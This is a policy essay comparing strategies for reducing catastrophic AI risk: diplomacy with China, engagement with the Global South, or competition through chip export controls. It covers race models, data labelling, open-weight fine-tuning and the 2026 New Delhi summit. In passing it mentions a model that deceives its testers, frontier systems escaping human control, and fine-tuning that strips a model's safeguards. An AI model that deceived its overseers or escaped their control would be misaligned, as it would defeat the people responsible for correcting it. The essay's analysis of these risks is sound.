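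A bigger difficulty is that the argument applies to Washington as much as to Beijing. Sheehan expects the two countries to make their most important decisions at home, not in talks with each other. An American who accepts the argument might therefore do more good working on American policy. The China-first view ranks only foreign engagement, and it holds only if outsiders can change what Chinese companies and officials do. A 2024 article in The Diplomat was optimistic about this because China was much more active on AI safety than many Western commentators supposed.

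### Safety as a public good

Reducing the risk of a global catastrophe is a public good, because everyone benefits whether or not they contributed. As 80,000 Hours points out, even a large country gets only part of the benefit of its own caution but bears the whole burden, including slower progress at home.

Suppose a safety measure costs a country 10 and brings the world benefits worth 30, of which that country receives a fifth, or 6. It loses 4 by acting alone. If a second country of the same size adopts the measure too, each pays 10 and receives 12, so both come out 2 ahead. Each would do better if only the other acted, since it would receive 6 and pay nothing. Governments have overcome problems like this before, for example in protecting the ozone layer.

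A country that slows down on AI may lose ground to its rival, and competitors who fear that may cut corners on safety. 80,000 Hours worries about this "race to the bottom", though it concedes in a footnote to its career review that such races are not inevitable. Being first is valuable in the drug industry too, yet regulation, legal liability and market pressure can stop companies from skimping on safety. No regulator or court has comparable power over the American and Chinese governments, so they would have to create the restraints themselves.

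### When racing is the best choice

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the race as a single decision made by two countries. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by putting less into safety. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe.

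The numbers in the table are invented. Winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20, and a cautious country has a one-in-four chance of beating a racing rival. The American payoff comes first in each pair.

| | China cautious (shared cost 10) | China races (shared cost 10) | China cautious (shared cost 30) | China races (shared cost 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US cautious** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
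| **US races** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

When the shared cost is 10, the United States does better by racing, whatever China does. It gets 70 instead of 60 if China is cautious, and 50 instead of 30 if China races. China faces the same choice, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries race and get 50, although each would get 60 if both were cautious.

When the shared loss is 30, a country that races against a cautious rival gets 50, less than the 60 it would get from caution. Each country now does best by making the same choice as the other. This is a coordination game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma.

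The line between the two games lies where the gain from racing equals the cost. Racing against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x, and winning is worth A − B more than losing. Both countries are stuck in the prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

With the numbers above, the left side is 0.25 × 80 = 20.

Assurance helps only in the coordination game. In the prisoner's dilemma, an American president who knew for certain that China would be cautious would still race, so inspections would achieve nothing unless something also changed how much the two governments feared a catastrophe or valued winning. In the coordination game, given the payoffs, the president should be cautious if the probability of Chinese caution is higher than 20 divided by the shared cost. That threshold is two-thirds at a cost of 30 and two-fifths at a cost of 50. Katzke and Futerman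 argue more generally that the worse a race would be for both sides, the less perfect verification has to be.

They also show how fear of a rival can push a worried government into racing. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China builds one if they hold back. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. If talks and inspections cut the 20% to 5%, they would hold back.

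Whether the two countries are in a game where restraint can hold depends on how likely and how bad their leaders think a catastrophe would be. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, puts the threshold at a probability of W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the loss from a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, restraint can hold once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 10%. If the two are equally large, the probability has to exceed 50%. Leaders act on their own estimates, so a president who thinks the chance is 1% may race where one who thinks it is 20% would not. Contact between scientists could therefore be useful well before any negotiation, if it brought both countries' leaders' estimates closer to the evidence.

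A country that is behind may be harder to persuade than the leader. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the winner takes everything and technical uncertainty is low, the paper's formula implies that two evenly matched countries can sustain a joint pause once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. For a country far behind, the figure rises to about four, because it has little hope of winning without racing. Below that level, the leader may pause while the country behind keeps racing.

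*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern among people playing a simulated race, where those who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. Two players who always played safe could expect 59 points each, while two who always played unsafe could expect 68 points each multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Playing safe therefore had the higher expected score once the risk of disaster passed about 13%.

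If China is somewhat behind, these results are a reason to spend effort there. But real leaders may not act as the model predicts. Trump, whose country is ahead, was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the lead.

The models also leave out companies, elections and differences in what the two governments want. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. If so, China has less to gain from being first and should find it easier to be cautious.

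### What each side learns about the other

Sheehan argues that when American and Chinese leaders know nothing about each other's safety work, each side will assume the other is doing none. He thinks talks help American officials predict what China will do, because they can often tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk or are reciting a line, though he does not expect talks to create trust. He would even share some techniques with an adversary, such as one that would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

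Ignorance is also dangerous in a crisis. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) warns that a government could mistake an AI system's malfunction for a deliberate attack and retaliate before it knew the difference. Only direct contact between the two countries could clear up such a mistake quickly, which a conference of developing countries could not do, however representative it was.

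But information can also speed up a race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that when countries learn each other's capabilities, they may compete less if they discover they are far apart, but harder if they discover they are close. An exchange that convinced Washington that China was only weeks behind might be worse than no exchange.

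Even a safety warning can lead a rival to speed up. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that publishes proof of a dangerous capability. Defenders respond by patching their software. A competitor learns that rushing is riskier than it thought, but it may also infer that the laboratory has pulled ahead, and so it sometimes speeds up. In the model, laboratories with the most valuable leads therefore publish such warnings less often. Ding's example is Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026, which OpenAI's chief executive called "fear-based marketing".

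The model also gives some reasons for optimism. If a laboratory gains nothing from warning others except a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, its warnings reduce the total risk even when they provoke a rival. Adding a confidential channel can also sharply reduce how often a public warning sets off a chase. Ding writes about companies, and governments have other motives, but the result favours private exchanges about hazards, such as the planned incident channel, over open comparisons of progress.

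### Two governments or nearly two hundred

Even Adan, who wants more countries to take part in negotiations, accepts that small groups agree faster. A deal between Washington and Beijing takes one negotiation, whereas in a deal among all 193 members of the United Nations, many governments would want something in return for their signatures.

Speed matters more if dangerous systems are close. In a longer version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the two countries choose again in every round between racing and developing steadily, and AGI has some chance of arriving each time. Until it does, both countries earn ordinary returns from less advanced AI. If steady development earns a country more in the meantime than racing would, those returns can keep both countries cautious while AGI looks distant, but they count for less as it approaches.

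If steady development earns 2 points more per round than racing in the prisoner's dilemma in the table, joint caution can last only while the chance of AGI arriving in the next round is below one in six. This is a reason to negotiate early. But if racing also earns more in the rounds before AGI arrives, which is easy to believe of a commercial industry, neither country would be cautious at any stage and starting early would gain nothing.

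There is little evidence that talks between two parties move quickly. The United States and China took 28 months to hold a second round, and the exchange due in November 2026 has apparently been delayed. Leaving out the other 191 governments removes their objections, but not the ones Washington and Beijing have to each other. The stronger argument for starting with these two is that if they cannot agree, adding other countries will not produce a rule that binds them both.

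### How few people do this work

The estimate that under 100 people worked on coordination between China and the West rests on a small count. In October 2021, 80,000 Hours looked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Partnership on AI and found that three of 60 people (5%) worked on China-related topics. Three more hires would have doubled the number. The count also left out anyone at a Chinese university or a security think tank.

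80,000 Hours has since updated other parts of the review, which now lists Chinese institutions as of 2026, but it still gives the 2021 estimate of under 100 people. That estimate is not a reliable current figure, because more organisations now work on AI safety in and with China than in 2018, when 80,000 Hours published its first guide, and the number of people has probably grown.

The 2018 guide also suggests the gap was never very large. Of the first ten or so China experts 80,000 Hours wanted, perhaps four would work on AI. It thought finding them would require 30 or more people to seriously try the path. A few good specialists could fill a need of that size, and the next dozen would add less. Even fewer people work in Africa, so scarcity alone cannot justify ranking China first.

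### A worked ranking

A funder could compare the two priorities by multiplying each region's share of the risk by the fraction of that share that one team could remove. Every figure here is invented. Suppose China accounts for 30% of the catastrophic risk that policy can affect, and a team working on China could cut that part by 0.1%. Suppose the Global South accounts for 3%, and a team there could cut its part by 1%. Each team would then remove 0.03% of the total. The rows below change one number at a time.

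| Assumption | China team removes | Global South team removes | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.03% | 0.03% | Tie |
| China accounts for 60% of the risk | 0.06% | 0.03% | China |
| China team cuts its part by only 0.05% | 0.015% | 0.03% | Global South |
| Global South accounts for 6% of the risk | 0.03% | 0.06% | Global South |
| Global South team cuts its part by only 0.5% | 0.03% | 0.015% | China |

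China's share of the risk is ten times as large in the starting case, so China ranks higher only if a team in the Global South is less than ten times as effective. Advocates of the China-first view can support the 30% by pointing to who builds the models, but they have much less support for the 0.1%. The best evidence for that figure is the talks of the past three years, which could also support a much lower number. A sceptic could therefore agree with them about where the danger comes from and still put the next grant elsewhere.

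The 0.1% also has to account for the chance of doing harm. If a team has a one-in-four chance of making matters worse by as much as it hoped to improve them, its average effect falls by half, which is enough to put the Global South ahead.

### Cautions from the career advisers

80,000 Hours recommends this work only "sometimes", for people whose personal fit is especially good, and calls its review a shallow investigation. It thinks the median person on this path will have little impact. To make a difference, that person has to be in the right place when decisions are made and have the judgement to improve them. AI also has to be dangerous enough for those decisions to matter, and the coordination problem has to be solvable but not one that would resolve on its own.

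If each of those four conditions had a 50% chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold one time in 16. The 0.1% in the worked ranking could then be the average of 15 teams that achieve nothing and one that cuts China's part of the risk by 1.6%. A foundation that funds many teams can accept those odds more easily than a person with one career.

Some people who try this work may do damage. One person acting alone on a mistaken judgement can set back everyone else in the field, and someone who takes a safety job at a Chinese AI company may mainly help it build AI faster. 80,000 Hours warned in its earlier guide that if the Chinese authorities blacklist an organisation, the setback is nearly irreversible.

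The career risks of working on China depend partly on the employer. Significant ties to China can prevent even an American citizen from getting a security clearance. 80,000 Hours cites Matthew Pottinger as a counterexample, since he spent seven years as a journalist in Beijing and later became US deputy national security adviser. Working for a foreign news outlet probably harms a career less than working for an institution linked to the Chinese government, but many of the places where a specialist on Chinese AI policy would learn the most have such links. An American who loses the chance of a clearance also loses some influence over the United States, the other country that builds frontier AI.

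## The case for giving the Global South equal or higher priority

Abungu and colleagues make the most detailed argument that developing countries matter to catastrophic risk. They worry about "highly capable AI", which they define as systems that outperform the best humans at advanced tasks, carry out their own plans and understand what gaining power would do for them. Their argument rests on the role of data centres, human feedback, open models and diplomacy, and doesn't assume that an Indian or Kenyan company will build the first such system. It can now be checked against three years of events.

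### Hosting the computers

In 2023 India already had a government supercomputer, AIRAWAT, that ranked 75th in the world, and the chip company Nvidia had agreed to build more powerful ones with the Indian conglomerate Reliance. Abungu and colleagues expected national pride to drive more such projects, and thought Washington was unlikely to cut India off from the best chips. Foreign companies might also train models in rented data centres. By one estimate from that year, between 325 and 1,400 data centres worldwide were large enough for an AI supercomputer (10 megawatts or more), and Abungu and colleagues believed that many in developing countries qualified. Some of their evidence is indirect. For South Africa they cite a 10-megawatt solar farm that supplies an Amazon data centre, but its output doesn't show how much power the computers draw.

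One objection is that American companies train their models at home, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in Iowa. The paper's answer is that training, unlike serving users, doesn't have to happen near anyone, and that poorer countries offer cheap land and governments eager for investment. Since then, around a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Reliance pledged about $110 billion over seven years for AI and data infrastructure, and the Adani Group pledged $100 billion by 2035 for data centres, according to The Wire's *AI Impact Summit 2026*. However, the sites may mostly run existing models for Indian customers rather than train new ones.

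A host government could require companies to report large training runs, inspect data centres at random and make owners check who is renting their machines. Those who make this argument concede that American regulation would probably still be the main restraint on American companies. Someone who holds the China-first view can argue that host governments have even less influence, because a company that dislikes India's rules can train elsewhere and Washington can use export controls to decide who gets the chips. The argument still holds for India and perhaps a few other hosts, where a local inspector might one day see a training run that nobody in Washington or Beijing would, but it gives no reason to prioritise the many countries that will never host a large training run.

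### Human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a model that a company has already trained on a large body of text. People compare the model's answers and mark the better ones. The company uses their choices to train a second model that predicts what people prefer, then adjusts the first model to score well with the second.

Much of this labour was cheap and came from poor countries. Sama, a San Francisco firm with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India, labelled harmful material for OpenAI and reportedly paid Kenyans about $13 to $16 a day. Even in 2023, though, not all the labour came from poor countries. OpenAI found the 40 labellers for one important RLHF study through two platforms with freelancers worldwide, and Anthropic used crowd workers in the United States. Abungu and colleagues thought RLHF would matter to highly capable AI because it might remain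 the main way to align models, and because its partial success would let companies present their systems as safe enough to keep building.

*Reimagining Data Work* (2026) reports that companies still use annotated data to refine models after initial training and usually outsource the annotation to low-income countries. Koebler found that nearly everyone he spoke to on a visit to Nairobi had been a data labeller or content moderator or knew someone who had (*'AI Is African Intelligence'*, 2026). Many labellers earn a few dollars a day.

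But frontier models now get less of their ability from human preferences. Since reasoning models appeared in 2024, laboratories have relied heavily on reinforcement learning with mathematics and coding problems that a program can mark, and on models that grade other models. When they need people, they often want programmers or doctors. A specialist whom the three authors cite suggested in 2023 that the more sophisticated labelling already went to richer countries. Companies seldom disclose who labels their data, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the feedback used to train a 2026 model came from Nairobi.

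The argument is weaker on how governments should use this position. The paper proposes higher minimum wages and taxes for the labelling industry, which would make RLHF more expensive and so make highly capable AI harder to build. If 10,000 Kenyan labellers earn $15 a day for 250 days a year, doubling their pay would cost the industry another $37.5 million a year. OpenAI and its partners planned to spend up to $500 billion on American computing infrastructure by 2029, as Aspen Digital notes, or roughly $125 billion a year. The pay rise would add 0.03% to that. The paper concedes that leading companies may absorb the cost.

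Companies can also move the work. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes employers sending it to wherever labour is cheaper. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) reports that most data workers there find tasks through global online platforms rather than a local employer. A tax in Kenya might therefore mainly put Kenyans out of work. RLHF is also largely a safety technique. If it became much more expensive, a careless company might do less of it and release a worse-behaved model.

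Better pay could also reduce risk by improving training data. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) reports that annotators in the Global South, afraid of not being paid, suppress their own judgement and guess what the client wants. A model trained on their labels learns those guesses instead of honest human preferences. Workers with more security would answer more honestly, which is a good but modest safety reason to protect them. The human-feedback claim still fails to show that labellers can influence who builds dangerous AI because, as the China-first side replies, they have no say in what a company builds and the company can replace them.

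### Modifying open-weight models

Altering a model whose weights are public takes very few resources compared with training a frontier model. Abungu and colleagues cite a method that cut the memory needed to fine-tune a model with 65 billion parameters from more than 780 gigabytes to 48, which fits on a single chip. Skilled people are also widely spread. India ranked second in the world for AI talent in a 2023 index, and another index found that Indian developers contributed 24% of AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, more than US developers did. South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya ranked between 55th and 62nd in the first index, so the claim about talent, like the one about computing, applies mostly to India and Singapore.

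One concern is that someone could turn a released model into an equally capable but misaligned one. The evidence that cheap modification adds ability is mixed. GPT-4 rated Vicuna, an open model fine-tuned on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations, at 92% of ChatGPT's quality, but more targeted tests showed that such imitators had copied the larger model's style without its knowledge. The more pressing danger is that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards while leaving its original abilities intact.

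Those who would put China first have a strong reply here. The company that publishes a model's weights decides what everyone else can modify, and many of those companies are Chinese, so the best time to act is before release, in Beijing or Hangzhou. Someone with one chip could also be in Germany as easily as in India. After release, however, no agreement between two governments can recall the files, and the country where the user lives has to police misuse.

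Under one proposal, developers who fine-tune the most advanced models would have to assess the risks, report them to an agency and get approval before releasing anything severely dangerous. A criminal would ignore this, and its proponents accept that most developing countries lack agencies strong enough to enforce it. Still, this is the strongest of the technical claims. It supports building a second line of defence in many countries, rich and poor, while leaving the first line with whoever releases the models.

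### Climate and patents

Fourth, Abungu and colleagues argue that developing countries have repeatedly changed international rules by uniting behind a shared account of what the problem is and who should bear the cost.

The first main case is the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. Many developing countries argued that a rapid move away from fossil fuels would slow their growth, and that rich countries should cut emissions first because they had caused most of the problem. India, the third-largest emitter, led the push. The final agreement asks developed countries to take the lead with absolute cuts across their economies and only encourages developing countries to move towards such targets over time.

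The second case concerns drug patents. A 1994 trade agreement, TRIPS, required members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to protect patents, including those on medicines, for at least 20 years. HIV was then spreading through countries that could not afford the drugs. Developing countries, led by South Africa, argued that public health should come before intellectual property, and in 2001 the African members asked for a special meeting on the subject. That November, WTO members declared in Doha that governments could choose their own grounds for compulsory licences, which let another manufacturer make a patented drug without the owner's consent. A 2003 decision allowed countries without drug factories to import the copies.

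The patent case is the closer match, because a few companies in rich countries owned the technology and poorer countries still won a change that those companies disliked. But the developing countries had leverage that they lack over AI. The WTO works by consensus, so they could block other business, and some of them had factories able to make the drugs. An Indian firm with a licence still couldn't copy a closed frontier model without its weights. In Paris, India's leverage was its emissions, since a deal without India would have left out a large part of the problem. The paper probably gives India too much credit, as the principle that rich countries should do more dates from the 1992 climate convention. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) adds that AI is harder to govern than the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, because it is opaque, changes fast and is mostly in private hands, and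 because governments treat it as a matter of national security.

A more serious problem is that in both cases developing countries used their influence to win more freedom for themselves. That was reasonable for medicines, but an agreement to prevent catastrophe has to restrict everyone who could cause one. The paper warns that if governments come to believe highly capable AI is essential to development, they may support weaker international rules and relax their own data and labour laws to attract AI companies. Their influence is a reason to talk to them early, but it could raise the risk as easily as lower it.

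The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the authors discuss more briefly, may be a better precedent. Most developing countries agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. The treaty also supports engaging China first, since the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1967 and other countries then negotiated changes. The authors would answer that governments shut out of the early talks become suspicious and may not sign. Their fourth claim still supports bringing developing countries into an agreement eventually, but it gives little reason to approach them before there is one to join.

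### The New Delhi summit

The AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, tested how much influence developing countries now have. It was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Delegations came from more than 100 countries, and 91 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, according to the Indian think tank CPPR's *India AI Summit*, up from 88 or 89 in early reports. Both the United States and China signed, though DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) described the Chinese presence as limited.

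Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) found that adoption and development had replaced safety as the organising idea. The summit's declaration called for affordable access to AI, open-source systems and respect for national sovereignty. The summit also launched voluntary projects, such as a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI.

Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) was more critical, calling the governance commitments minimal and "operationally thin". The declaration did little to settle how poorer countries would pay for computing, and the summit produced no new coalition of middle powers. The 2024 Seoul summit, with far fewer countries, had led ten governments and the EU to cooperate on AI safety science.

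The United States signed the New Delhi declaration after refusing to sign the previous summit's declaration in Paris. In New Delhi it was promoting American chips, cloud services and models as a way for partners to build "sovereign" AI, and a non-binding text about spreading AI suited that aim. Developing countries thus gained influence over the agenda, which required no concessions from the leading powers, but no rule that constrains a frontier company. The summit also showed that a forum led by the Global South may spend less time on catastrophic risks.

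### Should middle powers try to steer AI?

Leicht doubts that middle powers can steer frontier AI. He points to the EU's AI Act, the landmark attempt, which the EU has repeatedly delayed enforcing. If a European rule became a real burden on an American company, he argues, the company could ask its own government to intervene. He is just as sceptical of the campaign for international "red lines" at the United Nations, because the UN has no real power over an issue when a major power objects. Such campaigns can also backfire, because they let American opponents portray safety rules as foreign interference and make local advocates look ready to use their country's leverage for other people's goals.

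Leicht would rather have safety advocates pursue the national interest. Criminals may use AI against middle powers early because middle-power governments are paying less attention. If AI replaces workers and the revenue goes to American companies, a middle power cannot easily tax it. And if new military technology spreads unevenly, it could set off wars that upset relations between the great powers. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adopting frontier AI well. In a podcast episode presented by Tom Reed, Leicht goes further and proposes that allied democracies build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. That would add a third builder of such models, but probably not one in the Global South.

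Anthonio Oladimeji, the Nigerian organiser who wrote about Africa's missing voice in AI safety, agrees with much of this. Oladimeji says Nigerian officials find talk of existential risk abstract and Western, while the fear of a second economic colonisation, with Nigerian work and data enriching San Francisco, "lands immediately". But Oladimeji thinks Leicht is really writing about places like Canada and the EU, which have working institutions and enough influence for others to notice their interests. Nigeria has some 220 million people and almost no representation where governments and companies make decisions about AI. Its first problem is "how do we get into the game at all" before others set the rules.

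Oladimeji also rejects the choice between national interest and global risk, arguing that a Nigerian official who understands misuse and failures of oversight can protect Nigerians better and contribute more at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that develops some of these standards. That is plausible, but it doesn't answer Leicht's point about power, because a seat at the ITU gives Nigeria a say over technical standards but not over what OpenAI trains next year.

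Small groups with a practical task may offer the Global South more. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) proposes that middle powers respond together to models like Mythos, building on an existing network that shares information about AI risks and includes Kenya, Japan, Britain and the EU. Kenya would get earlier warnings and take part in the response without having to persuade Washington.

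Leicht's argument weakens the diplomatic case for the Global South but gives another reason to work there, which is to build resilience. Better defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks or engineered diseases would limit the damage no matter who built the model. Those who put China first can reply that such defences would do much less against a frontier system that escaped human control. The resilience argument therefore applies mainly to misuse.

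### Where one adviser can matter

Officials in smaller states get little expert advice on AI. Companies, law firms and think tanks respond to consultations in Washington or Brussels, but a ministry in a small country may hear from almost nobody, so one good submission there could shape the whole text of a policy.

It is hard to find a well-documented case in AI of a few people influencing international governance through a small government, but climate law has one. In 2019, 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific began asking Pacific governments to take climate change to the International Court of Justice. Vanuatu, a country of about 300,000 people, took up the idea. The UN General Assembly adopted its request by consensus in March 2023, and in July 2025 the court advised that states have legal duties to protect the climate. The effort took six years and a large international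 campaign, and the opinion is not binding.

Suppose a submission has a 10% chance of changing a small country's AI policy and a 0.1% chance of changing China's. The work in the small country is then worth more only if its policy matters more than a hundredth as much as China's. A small country's policy could easily matter that much for protecting its own citizens, but most probably don't for preventing a frontier catastrophe, unless other countries copy them or they affect an important vote. Mistakes also do more harm where advisers are scarce, because an official whose first adviser on AI safety turns out to be an amateur may not agree to meet a second.

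### The fairness argument

The argument from fairness doesn't depend on any of these estimates. *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* (LaForge, 2024) reports that of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines written between 2011 and 2023, two-thirds came from the United States, Europe or China and 7% from Latin America and Africa. LaForge contrasts rich countries' fear of misuse with a fear elsewhere of "missed use", that people could go without better medicine, farming or schooling because AI never reached them. A licensing system that suits the European Union could stifle start-ups in Nairobi. He wants both risks to be given equal weight, and a forum in which governments and donors would pay for shared computing and data.

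Research ICT Africa makes a related complaint that global safety talks dwell on frontier risks and ignore harms already present in Africa, such as targeted hate and damage to elections. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) notes that online platforms assign few or no moderators to some of the regions most exposed to incitement, despite the violence in Myanmar and Ethiopia's Tigray region.

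Data workers have perhaps the most direct claim, because they helped make AI products. Michael Geoffrey Asia, secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told Koebler that he spent eight hours a day annotating pornography, then worked a second job posing as an AI companion. He and other labellers developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress. The association wants better pay, mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. Nabiswa's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* reports that more than 100 former outsourcing workers in Kenya are also seeking accountability for their treatment.

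These demands conflict with the China-first view only when the United States and China start making rules. If the two agreed to restrict open-weight models, they might lower the risk for everyone but take away the cheapest advanced AI available to poorer countries. Those countries would have a strong claim to be consulted before such an agreement and to be given some other form of access in return.

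## The case for competing with China rather than negotiating

Those who prioritize China and those who prioritize the Global South both assume that diplomacy can make AI less dangerous. Supporters of the competition-first view doubt that diplomacy with China can do this, and would rather protect the American lead, mainly by denying China the best chips.

### What a lead is meant to buy

Two essays from 2024 helped to spread this view. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described an "entente strategy" in which allied countries build AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. The allies would offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies. Those that didn't would face a military with better AI. In *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar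 programme of computing and energy to beat China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a similar belief inside the Biden administration that whoever built AGI first would gain a lasting advantage.

Aschenbrenner also argued that a lead gives companies time for safety work. If American companies were 18 months ahead and found that their newest model deceived its testers, they could spend six months on the problem and still be a year ahead. If they were only three months ahead, the same delay would put China in front, and the US government would be tempted to let the companies deploy the model anyway.

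For someone who worries about catastrophe, this is a better reason to compete than national pride. Competing also requires no trust in Beijing, because chip controls slow Chinese companies whether or not Chinese officials mean what they say about safety.

### Objections to talks

Chinese officials may come to talks wanting something other than safety, as they did in Geneva in 2024, when they sought relief from export controls. Kimmel, a former US diplomat who favours talks, says American sceptics also suspect that Beijing may use long negotiations to delay binding rules and cite a dialogue as proof that it is a "responsible power". Kimmel adds that American officials may also want to talk and do nothing, since a dialogue gives them something to announce after a difficult summit.

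Talks about testing could give away secrets. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) wants the United States and China to compare how they test models for extreme risks, but without explaining how testers get a model to reveal sensitive data or sharing the specialist biology that developers feed into one. These limits would protect the most dangerous details but make the exchange less useful to both sides.

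Some Americans suspect Beijing of trying to slow the United States down on AI. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at an event with two Chinese scientists. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, responded that Chinese propagandists were trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres. Kelly's group receives money from Meta, which builds data centres. The worry is still reasonable, because a joint slowdown that only American companies observed would give China the lead.

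Sceptics also doubt that Beijing would keep its promises. Kimmel notes that in 2015 the American and Chinese governments promised not to hack for trade secrets "with the intent" of helping their own companies. The agreement soon failed, partly because neither government trusted the other to judge intent. A promise to prevent "malicious use" of AI, a phrase Xi used in July 2026, would have the same weakness. Xi also called for AI that is "secure and controllable", which could mean protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreigners. Outsiders would struggle to check whether China was keeping a promise based on either phrase.

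A political crisis can also close a channel when the two countries most need it. China suspended military, law-enforcement and climate talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. The planned AI incident channel could fail in the same way.

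People who have negotiated with China officially expect less from AI talks than people who meet Chinese experts unofficially. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial dialogues to rate twelve topics for government talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The unofficial group was more hopeful about nearly everything. The sample is only thirteen of one person's contacts, but the former officials' pessimism fits the slow progress since Geneva.

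The last objection is that talks legitimize an authoritarian government's rules. Bessent wrote in spring 2026 that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any country but the United States "set the global standard". If Washington signed a broad statement about "controllable" AI, Beijing could cite it to defend censorship. A narrow agreement to warn each other about accidents carries much less of this risk, because it need not mention which outputs a model may produce. Kimmel would leave censorship out of the talks, since the two sides will never agree on it.

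### Chips for safety

Many sceptics fear that talks will end in a "chips for safety" trade, in which the United States eases export controls on advanced chips and China commits to stronger safety measures. The two governments would first have to agree on which chips and which measures, for example 100,000 chips in return for testing every leading Chinese model for the ability to help design a pathogen. Washington would then issue licences, and the chips would arrive in China. Chinese companies would run the tests, and American officials would look for evidence that the tests were real. If the evidence was poor, Washington would stop issuing licences.

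By the time the United States discovered any cheating, China would already have the chips. Sending them in four batches of 25,000 and checking after each one would limit the loss, but China would still keep 50,000 if the cheating was discovered after the second batch. A company could quickly stop testing, and the United States could not get them back. Even if China kept its word, it would use the chips to build more capable models, so the deal would improve the tests but increase the danger they are supposed to detect.

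Singer, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, supports talks but thinks Washington should reject this trade in 2026 as it did in 2024. He also considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable". He gives little reasoning for either view, but his account of China suggests an argument. If Chinese laboratories have begun testing for extreme risks because they take those risks seriously, the United States does not need to offer anything in exchange for the testing.

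Kimmel would keep export controls in the economic talks and out of the safety talks. That has become harder because Bessent and He Lifeng now run both the trade talks and the AI talks.

In January 2026 Washington also gave up some of its bargaining power when it began licensing sales of the H200, a powerful chip, to China in return for a tariff rather than a safety commitment.

### The H200 licences

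The H200 is Nvidia's second-tier AI processor, which companies use to train and run advanced models. The United States introduced export controls on such chips in 2022. After meeting Xi in 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. In January 2026 the Commerce Department, which had been refusing almost all applications, began to judge them case by case. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the Taiwan-made chips enter the United States and incur a 25% tariff before going on to China.

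EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the other conditions. Sellers had to show that American customers would still have enough chips, that Chinese buyers had compliance and screening procedures, and that the chips had been independently tested in the United States. None of these conditions concerns how safely the buyer develops AI.

In November, Brian Mast, a Republican congressman, published licensing records that the government normally keeps secret. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon classes as Chinese military companies. Tencent and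 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could each buy 150,000 chips, including their subsidiaries' purchases from Nvidia's rival AMD. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

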